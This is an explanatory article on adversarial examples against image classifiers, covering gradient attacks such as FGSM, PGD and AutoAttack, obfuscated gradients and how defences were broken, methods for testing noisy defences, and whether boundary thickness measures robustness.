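# Wide decision boundaries and feature noise as defences against adversarial examples

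## What does it mean for a classifier to resist small changes to its input?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. Someone who knows how a network works can make it return a wrong label, often with high confidence, by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called such alterations "small but intentionally worst-case". They must be chosen deliberately, because random alterations of the same size usually don't cause an error.

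Two families of defences try to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. One changes the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) to widen the region around the border between two classes. The other adds random noise to the values the network computes internally. When such a defence scores well in a test, fooling inputs may have become rarer or farther from the original inputs. They may also be unchanged, and the attack used in the test may have failed to find them. To tell these cases apart, we need some definitions, a little geometry and an understanding of how attacks work.

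### Scores, boundaries and margins

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so the network receives a vector x of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. From these the network computes one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z₁₀ into positive numbers that sum to one,

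pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and people read pᵢ as the network's confidence in class i. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the true class, which is small when that confidence is high.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their logits are equal, as defined in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). (Where a third class scores higher than both, crossing this surface leaves the label unchanged.) An attacker adds a change δ to the input to push it over a boundary. The perturbation budget, epsilon or ε, limits the size of δ, which can be measured in different ways. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Under the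 most common budget, 8/255 in L-infinity, the attacker may move every colour value in the picture by up to eight of its 255 steps.

Two quantities describe how far a correctly classified input is from being misclassified, and they are easy to confuse. The input margin is the distance from the input to the nearest decision boundary, in the stated norm. The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger. With two classes and an initial logit margin of 1, this raises the softmax confidence from 73% to 99.995%. But logits that were equal are still equal, so the boundary and every adversarial example stay where they were. A third measure, boundary thickness, concerns the distance between two confidence levels on a line across the boundary.

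### The linear case

One can calculate the input margin of a linear classifier by hand. A two-class linear classifier can use a single score s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each input value. The sign of the score determines the label, and the boundary is the set of points where s(x) = 0. If the classifier has two logits, s is their difference, so |s(x)| is the logit margin of a correctly classified point. A change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ, so the attacker reaches the boundary when w·δ = −s(x). The input margin is the size of the smallest such δ.

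For L2 changes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along w. The smallest sufficient change therefore has length

|s(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

For L-infinity changes, no coordinate of δ exceeds ‖δ‖∞, so |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖∞ ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Equality holds when the attacker moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that its own weight makes harmful. The distance is then

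|s(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that a linear classifier's L-p distance from an input to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the L-q norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An attacker limited to changes of L-infinity norm ε can therefore shift the score by at most ε‖w‖₁.

A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 values. If every weight is +0.05 or −0.05, the L1 norm of the weights is 3,072 × 0.05 = 153.6. With ε set to 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst change moves the score by 153.6 × 0.031, or about 4.8. If a coin toss decides the sign of each coordinate's change instead, every coordinate still moves by 8/255, but most of the shifts cancel. The average effect is then zero, with a standard deviation of 0.031 × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.09. The worst change moves the score by √3,072, or roughly 55, times this standard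 deviation, and the ratio grows with the number of input values.

A classifier that withstands random noise can still be easy to attack. For example, a picture with a score of 3 lies 3/153.6 ≈ 0.02 from the boundary in L-infinity, or about 5/255. This is well inside the budget, so an attacker who knows w would succeed at the first attempt. Random signs would need to produce a shift of more than 34 standard deviations to change the label, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is below one in 10²⁵⁰. A tester who added random noise to this picture would in practice never see an error, however long the test ran.

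### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

Neural networks are not linear, and no simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, so attackers have to search. How well they can search depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with each input value. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or build adversarial examples against another network and hope that they transfer to the target.

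The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every input value by ε in the direction of that gradient's sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The fast gradient sign method approximates the network as locally linear and makes the L-infinity change that is worst for that approximation. It works surprisingly well for a method that needs so little computation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a maxout network, one of the stronger designs of the time, misclassified 89.4% of the resulting inputs with an average confidence of 97.6%.

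Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. But many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions lie on different linear pieces, with more changes of piece along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is a serious objection to the strict form of the linear explanation. It is a weaker objection to the arithmetic above, because the number of pieces crossed does not measure how much the slope changes between them, and many small shifts in a harmful direction can still add up.

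Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and moves any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attacker then repeats the process from the new point. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM overshoots. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical set-up of 20 or 100 steps of size ε/10.

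PGD leaves its user several choices, such as the step size and the loss, and a poor choice can make a defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of that freedom by running a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences that rescaling the logits doesn't change. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square, is a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes. It uses no gradients, so it can check for obfuscated gradients, which mislead gradient-based attacks. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the extra attacks often add little. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square found nothing that the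 two PGD variants had missed, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out as too weak to matter for its models.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the same attacks as a defence. At every step, the training program attacks the current model, usually with PGD, and updates the weights to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Formally, the aim is to solve a min–max problem by finding the weights that minimise the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause for each input, averaged over the training data. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the procedure does not guarantee robustness.

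PGD training makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy recorded for each, whether from AutoAttack or another attack. On CIFAR-10 test images, a normally trained network correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and 0.0% of those attacked at L-infinity 8/255. The entry for Madry and colleagues, who made PGD training the standard method, has 87.14% and 44.04%. Zhao explains the loss of ordinary accuracy with a toy model in which one feature nearly always matches the label and many others each correlate with it very weakly. A classifier that averages the weak features can be highly accurate, but a small change to all of them at once wipes out their combined signal, so a robust classifier can't rely on them.

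Paiton and colleagues measured how far the boundary actually moves. For 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images they searched for the nearest boundary point in L2, and then for further boundary points in directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The nearest points imply these accuracies:

| L2 length of the change | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.25% | 51.43% | 1.91% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
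| Adversarial training | 90.83% | 86.29% | 79.93% | 65.4% | 36.33% | 2.72% |

Adversarial training also made fooling inputs rarer. In the normally trained network, a perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth direction alone reduced accuracy to 10.48%, so adversarial examples there are not isolated points. In the adversarially trained network, at length 0.5, accuracy was 65.4% along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth, the latter close to the accuracy on unaltered images. All of these distances come from a search, and a better search might find a nearer boundary.

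### Reading a robust accuracy figure

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a specified attack. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because another attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and stronger attacks can only lower this bound.

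An entry near the top of the RobustBench table adds an operator called MeanSparse to the leaderboard's best network, which scores 73.71% on its own. With the operator, the network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. Evaluators then ran PGD variants that replaced the operator with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network, so the whole apparent gain had come from AutoAttack's difficulty in attacking the modified network.

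A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on the share of images that withstand every change within the budget. For one small network on the same leaderboard, a verification method proves that this share is at least 32.24% of test images. AutoAttack fails to break 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and there is no comparable proof for the models at the top of the leaderboard.

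An adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024, has 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The first figure is the baseline for later results. The model led RobustBench in April 2026, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still treats about 74% as the state of the art. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher figure, 74.97% for the transformer ViT-L/2, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), but they measured it themselves and the model does not appear on the leaderboard. The same architecture reached 86.06% at an L2 budget of 0.5, but figures under different norms and budgets are not comparable.

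Further progress with this approach looks likely to require much more computation. The leading model needed 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, the trend that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. Part of the remaining shortfall may come from the images rather than the networks, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that some of the attacked images fool people too.

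RobustBench excludes models that use randomness when they make a prediction, on the grounds that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. In principle, it makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. A noisy network whose developers report more than 73.71% has therefore not beaten the leaderboard's best model under the leaderboard's rules, and its score depends on the attack they chose.

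## How can a classifier look robust when it is not?

A gradient attack can fail on a picture because there is no adversarial example within the budget, or because there is one but the gradients don't lead the attacker to it. The classifier is robust at that picture only in the first case, but the test result is the same in both.

Rounding a classifier's score is an easy way to make it look robust when it is not. If a linear classifier that FGSM fools on nearly every picture has its score rounded to three decimal places before the label is chosen, almost no label changes, and nearly all the same adversarial examples still work. But the rounded score changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Robust accuracy under PGD would jump from near zero to roughly the accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker could still estimate the slope without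 a gradient by changing the input enough to shift the rounded score and comparing the scores before and after. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show that gradient attacks are not always the strongest.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to describe defences whose design spoils the gradient. They distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients and treated them all as a special case of gradient masking, an older term that also covers networks that learn misleading gradients during training.

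Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. A defence called thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Numerical instability can be accidental. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. On a computer, exp(y) exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number once y passes about 88, and the gradient becomes unstable. The defence failed once they removed this step.

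Stochastic gradients arise when the classifier uses random numbers, either inside the network or to transform the picture before it enters the network. Each run gives the gradient for one draw of the noise, and this gradient may point in a very different direction from the gradient of the average response.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations. A defence called PixelDefend uses a generative model to rewrite the picture, value by value, into a more probable one before the classifier receives it. To differentiate through such a chain, the attacker multiplies one derivative per stage. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000, so the result is useless either way. (Very large logits can make gradients vanish too, without any long chain.)

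Athalye and colleagues gave a remedy for each kind. For shattered gradients, they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth stand-in had replaced the troublesome step. For thermometer encoding, the stand-in replaces each jump with a ramp. The evaluators who exposed the MeanSparse operator on RobustBench used the same idea. For long chains, the attacker can search over a different variable that only produces pictures the chain would leave unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain. For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages them, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

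### What happened to nine published defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these attacks to nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Two of the nine were forms of adversarial training, and neither relied on obfuscated gradients. Madry and colleagues' PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The other, cascade adversarial training, kept 15% at half that budget, close to the 16% its developers had reported.

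The other seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of them completely and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. For five of the seven, accuracy under the new attacks can be compared directly with the accuracy that the developers had measured. ImageNet, in the table, is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

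| Defence | Images and budget | Developers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | ImageNet, small L2 budget | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L-infinity about 4/255 | 76.7% | 9% |

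Random resizing and padding is the simplest random defence of the five. It enlarges a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 331, then places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The developers' strongest attack optimised one change against a small, fixed set of these patterns, and they dismissed an attack on the full range as "computationally impossible". An attacker can instead draw fresh patterns at each step, without trying them all, so that the change cannot overfit to a few. When Athalye and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

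Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) keeps a random selection of the activations in each layer, favouring large ones, then scales those up and sets the rest to zero. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) reported 83.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 76.7% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Their iterative attack averaged ten noisy gradients per step, but took only four steps at this budget. Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten gradients, but they ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed, and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that had made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

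These two figures come from a weakened copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explained that SAP classifies a picture by averaging the outputs of many noisy runs, and that Carlini's re-implementation had omitted this step. To recover the published accuracy on unaltered images, he had doubled the number of random draws per layer, which reduces the noise. In a wide layer, an activation of average size has about a 63% chance of surviving under the published setting and about an 86% chance with twice the draws. The 2018 attack no longer worked against the correct version. Even after more than 10,000 steps at 0.031, it got fewer than half of the pictures classified as a chosen wrong class.

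Dhillon and Carlini then tested SAP on adversarial examples made on the same network without noise. These succeeded 70% of the time, so an attacker who ignored the noise did better than one who tried to follow its gradients. They therefore ran SAP forwards as usual but computed the gradient through the noise-free network. This use of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 verdict on SAP was right, although the attack behind it would have failed on the correct version of the defence, so the 9% and 0% figures are best quoted with the correction. A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness, since an EOT attack with thousands of steps failed in most cases even though the correct version had adversarial examples for almost every picture.

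### Averaging gradients over the noise

EOT follows from a short calculation. Write f(x, r) for the loss of a noisy classifier on input x when its random numbers are r. The attacker doesn't know which r the classifier will draw, and so tries to raise the average loss over all draws. For a smooth f, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ₓ E[f(x, r)] = E[∇ₓ f(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(x, rᵢ).

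At each step, the attacker runs the classifier n times on the current picture, with fresh noise each time, and averages the n resulting gradients. The attacker then moves each input value in the direction of the sign of its average gradient and brings the picture back into the permitted region, as in ordinary PGD.

Averaging more samples makes each component of a noisy gradient estimate more likely to have the right sign. Suppose that one component is normally distributed from run to run, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single sample has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of n samples has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so it has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 84% for 100 samples and 99.9% for 1,000.

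To see what this does to an attack, return to the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.05. At a budget of 8/255 the worst change shifts its score by 4.8. Now let the attacker observe each weight with noise ten times as large as the weight itself, the same ratio as above, and take one full-sized step:

| Gradients averaged | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given sign is right | 54% | 62% | 84% | 99.9% |
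| Average harmful shift in the score | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

A picture with a score of 3 keeps its label when an attacker averages one or ten gradients but loses it when the attacker averages a hundred, even though the boundary has not moved. Taking many small steps also helps the attacker, because errors in different steps partly cancel, so a tester can to some extent take more steps instead of averaging more gradients.

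Computing many noisy gradients for each attack step takes a long time. Dhillon and colleagues reported that one noisy gradient for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so a single attack step with 1,000 samples took about six hours. A hundred such steps would take more than three weeks. Developers understandably stop earlier, but a slow attack doesn't make the classifier robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand steps, are artificial, because if one of two equally robust defences takes ten times as long to attack, the extra time doesn't make it more robust.

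EOT also needs a usable gradient in every run. If we add random noise to the input of the rounded classifier from the beginning of this section, its average score varies smoothly with the input, but each run still has a gradient of zero, so the average of those gradients is also zero. The formula above fails here because f is not smooth. Athalye and colleagues met this problem with image quilting, a defence that rebuilds a picture from small patches of other pictures and is both random and non-differentiable. They broke it by combining EOT with BPDA.

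### Five warning signs, and why their absence proves nothing

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. An iterative attack can correct its course after the first step, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. With thermometer encoding plus adversarial training, the developers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from another network left 67%.
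- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not reach 100% success. With colour values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can already turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell the pictures apart. Yet Tramèr and colleagues noted a published defence for which attacks at this budget had failed to reduce accuracy to zero.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more points per picture, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Random changes are so much weaker than well-chosen ones that this should not happen.
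- A larger budget does not bring more success. It permits every change that the smaller budget permits, and many others.

Each of these signs comes from comparing different attacks, or two settings of the same attack. If every attack in the test is weak, the results can still come out in the expected order. PGD may beat FGSM, white-box attacks may beat transferred examples, and success may rise steadily with the budget, even though a better attack would have succeeded on nearly every picture. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masked gradients. One noise defence passed all five checks and still lost accuracy under a later attack.

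Noise can also set off the random-search sign falsely. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier that samples random values inside a generative model, and a few thousand random changes reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%. They then found that the classifier also mislabelled unaltered pictures in 5% to 10% of runs. At an error rate of 5%, submitting the same unaltered picture 100 times has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one mistake. Anyone testing a stochastic classifier therefore has to state how many runs make up one prediction and how many wrong answers count as a success. The ten-out-of-ten rule is strict towards the attacker, but SAP, in the 2018 version, still kept less than 10% accuracy under it at a perturbation size of 0.031.

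### How to test a noisy classifier

A sensible test begins without the noise. The tester switches it off, attacks the remaining network as strongly as possible and records its robust accuracy. If the developers also used adversarial training, much of the robustness may come from that. The tester then gives the adversarial examples from the noise-free network to the noisy one. Dhillon and colleagues did this in 2018, and the result contained a clear warning:

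| CIFAR-10 accuracy at L-infinity | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without noise, attacked directly | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| SAP, attacked through its own noisy gradients | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| SAP, attacked with examples from the noise-free network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

They correctly attributed the gap between the last two rows to SAP's gradients, which were noisy and took a lot of computation. But even the last row overstated the robustness, because transferred examples can reveal a problem without measuring its size. At 4/255, that row suggests that noise raised accuracy from 31.0% to 50.8%, but the 2020 attack reduced accuracy to 0.1% at twice that budget.

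Next, the tester raises the number of steps and of EOT samples together until accuracy stops falling, and restarts the attack from several random points. *AUTO-ART*, a preprint in which the independent researcher Talluri (2026) presents his own testing tool, recommends at least 50 random draws when testing stochastic defences. That is better than the ten draws common in 2018, but no fixed number is safe. In the example above, 50 samples would give the right sign only 76% of the time. Accuracy may also stop falling only because the attack has reached its own limit, as happened with the correct version of SAP.

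Some researchers also record what happens during the attack, such as how the loss grows and whether successive gradients align. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested how much one can infer from such curves. Durgule adversarially trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey-scale pictures of clothing, using an L-infinity budget of 0.1 for one network and 0.2 for another. Under a 20-step PGD attack, their average losses rose similarly, ending at 0.388 for the first and 0.440 for the second. At a budget of 0.2, however, the first network's robust accuracy was 8.35% and the second's was 68.24%. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness.

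The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1. The two networks have robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26% at that budget, so one would expect similar curves. A safer reading is that a loss curve at one budget reveals little about another. His measurements of gradient direction are more useful to a tester. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no agreement. If both robust accuracies are right, disagreement between gradients doesn't by itself show that a network is fragile. But Durgule used neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack, so part of the 68.24% might be due to gradient masking.

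An attack that optimises the wrong loss can fail however many steps and samples it uses, so the tester also needs to vary the loss. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that adds noise to a picture many times and rejects it as adversarial if the logits change too much. Its developers had tried PGD with EOT and reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks. EOT averages over the noise, which made the adversarial examples stable, but PGD pushes confidence in the wrong class as high as it can, and the detector reacted to this abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked picture the same logits. The defence detected 17% of the attacks that used this loss, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they added EOT to the new loss, the defence detected none of the attacks,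 and all of them fooled the classifier. The original evaluation had shown no clear warning signs, although Tramèr and colleagues remark that it reported little beyond the detection rates.

Gradient-free attacks help test whether gradient-based attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative. An instructive case is k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations are kept and make the output jump. The developers intended this to make gradients useless, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with adversarial training and 13.1% without it. Their attacks used 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly, with adversarial examples appearing apparently by chance. They then plotted the logit margin along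 a random direction. Within a change of 0.1% of the input range, they found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, so a gradient measured on one plateau gives no information about the next.

They solved this by estimating the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations of the input at each of 100 steps. This reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training, and from 13.1% to 0% without it. The averaging resembles EOT, but the attacker supplies the randomness. The result also means that the defence had made adversarial training less effective, because a network learns to resist the attacks used in training, and it learns little if obfuscated gradients weaken those attacks. Athalye and colleagues had seen a milder form of this with thermometer encoding, which kept 30% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, less than adversarial training kept alone.

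*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares PGD with a gradient-free attack, SPSA, on a range of classifiers that score a picture by its similarity to the training pictures. SPSA moves all input values slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss. For most models SPSA was the weaker attack, as expected. For example, a classifier based on the Laplacian kernel, a common measure of similarity, kept 66.33% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under PGD at 8/255 and 78.63% under SPSA.

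The order was reversed in one family, random feature classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel, where SPSA reduced accuracy substantially below the white-box figure. Instead of comparing an input with training pictures, these classifiers sum waves with random frequencies. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the model draws those frequencies. The Laplacian kernel requires a Cauchy distribution, which produces extremely large values far more often than a normal distribution does. Very high-frequency waves put fine ripples on the score, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the slope a short distance away. In the version for the Gaussian kernel, large frequencies are rarer, and PGD recovers after a few steps. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

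This is good evidence of masking in one family but weaker evidence of its absence in the others, although Yadav and colleagues treat it as confirmation. For most models, they estimated a gradient with 784 components by averaging only 16 random directions. This makes SPSA a weak attack, which can do worse than PGD even when PGD is itself failing. Their "AutoAttack" also includes only one of AutoAttack's four parts, the version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

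According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights may represent pictures quite differently. Transfer works well when the attacker can turn the defended model into a nearly identical one that is easier to attack, for example by removing the noise from SAP.

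A tester who runs several attacks should count a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it. The resulting accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack.

### Designing an attack for the defence

The last step is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after learning exactly how the defence works. By 2020 nearly all developers reported one, but Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and showed, using existing techniques, that every one was substantially less robust than claimed. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own.

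Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, guessed why the original attacks might have failed, tested the guess and built the simplest attack that followed from it. If a defence was differentiable from end to end, they attacked all of it at once. If it had many parts, they looked for the one or two it mainly depended on. They also checked that a higher loss meant a more successful attack, since otherwise even a perfect search could return an image that does not fool the classifier. The developers of all but one of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining developers did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it, not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

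They also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Standard attack suites have still improved practice. Talluri recounts that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. But he also cites a later attack, based on splitting the loss into its parts, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. For defences that use a diffusion model and random noise to clean the picture, he reports that robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and drew enough samples, even when the defence took a majority vote over many runs. Talluri says that his own tool was right in 92% of the cases where it flagged gradient masking, but a tester also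 needs to know how many cases it missed.

Language models may eventually do some of this work. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which AI agents tried to break published defences without human help. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises and 13% of the defences in their original research code. Another succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in their original code. Models have improved considerably since then, so these figures probably understate what an automated attacker can do now.

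## Does a wider decision boundary mean a more robust classifier?

A defence that changes only the training loss produces an ordinary network. The network uses no random numbers and usually has informative gradients, so PGD can attack it without special adjustments. The main doubt is whether the quantity the defence improves is related to the distance from a picture to the nearest adversarial example. For boundary thickness, we can partly answer this by calculation, because thickness can change while that distance stays the same.

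### Measuring thickness

The decision boundary itself is a surface without any width. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measured how far one has to travel near the boundary for the classifier's confidence to pass from one chosen level to another. Take two inputs, x_r and x_s, which the classifier labels i and j, and write g(x) = pᵢ(x) − pⱼ(x) for the difference between its confidence in the two classes. This difference is positive at x_r, negative at x_s and zero at the boundary. The thickness between levels α and β is

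Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ], where x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s.

The term 1{…} equals one where g lies between the two levels and zero elsewhere, so the integral is the fraction of the line on which g lies between them. A line of length 2 with g between the levels on 30% of it contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. E averages over many pairs.

The answer depends on the pairs and the levels. Yang and colleagues drew x_r at random from the training pictures and made x_s by attacking x_r with PGD in L2, aiming at a random wrong class. They ran the network at 128 points along each line and averaged over 320 lines. They normally set α to 0 and β to 0.75, which with two classes means confidences of 50% and 87.5%, so they measured only the side of the boundary on which x_r lies. (They also rescaled the pixel values first, which makes their distances about five times as large as on the usual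 scale from 0 to 1.)

Thickness could instead be measured along lines between two ordinary pictures, which takes less computation, but such a line may cross the boundary at a slant. If the boundary is flat, a line at 60 degrees to the shortest route doubles the measured thickness. Random pairs gave much larger values, although the ranking of the training methods stayed the same. A poor attack can also inflate measured thickness by choosing a slanted line, much as it inflates robust accuracy. An attack too small to reach the boundary reduces measured thickness, because the line ends before g has passed through all the levels.

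### Doubling the thickness without moving the boundary

A linear classifier with two classes and score s(x) = w·x + b has softmax confidences σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Then g = 2σ(s) − 1, which is 0 when s = 0 and 0.75 when s = ln 7, or about 1.95. A step of length d along w changes the score by d‖w‖₂, so the thickness is

1.95 / ‖w‖₂.

Halving w and b doubles this. It also halves every picture's score, so each picture's distance from the boundary, |s|/‖w‖₂, does not change. For a picture that starts with a score of 6:

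| | Original | w and b halved | Halved again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₂ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Score of the picture | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Confidence in the correct class | 99.8% | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| Thickness by the formula | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| Thickness measured from the picture | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

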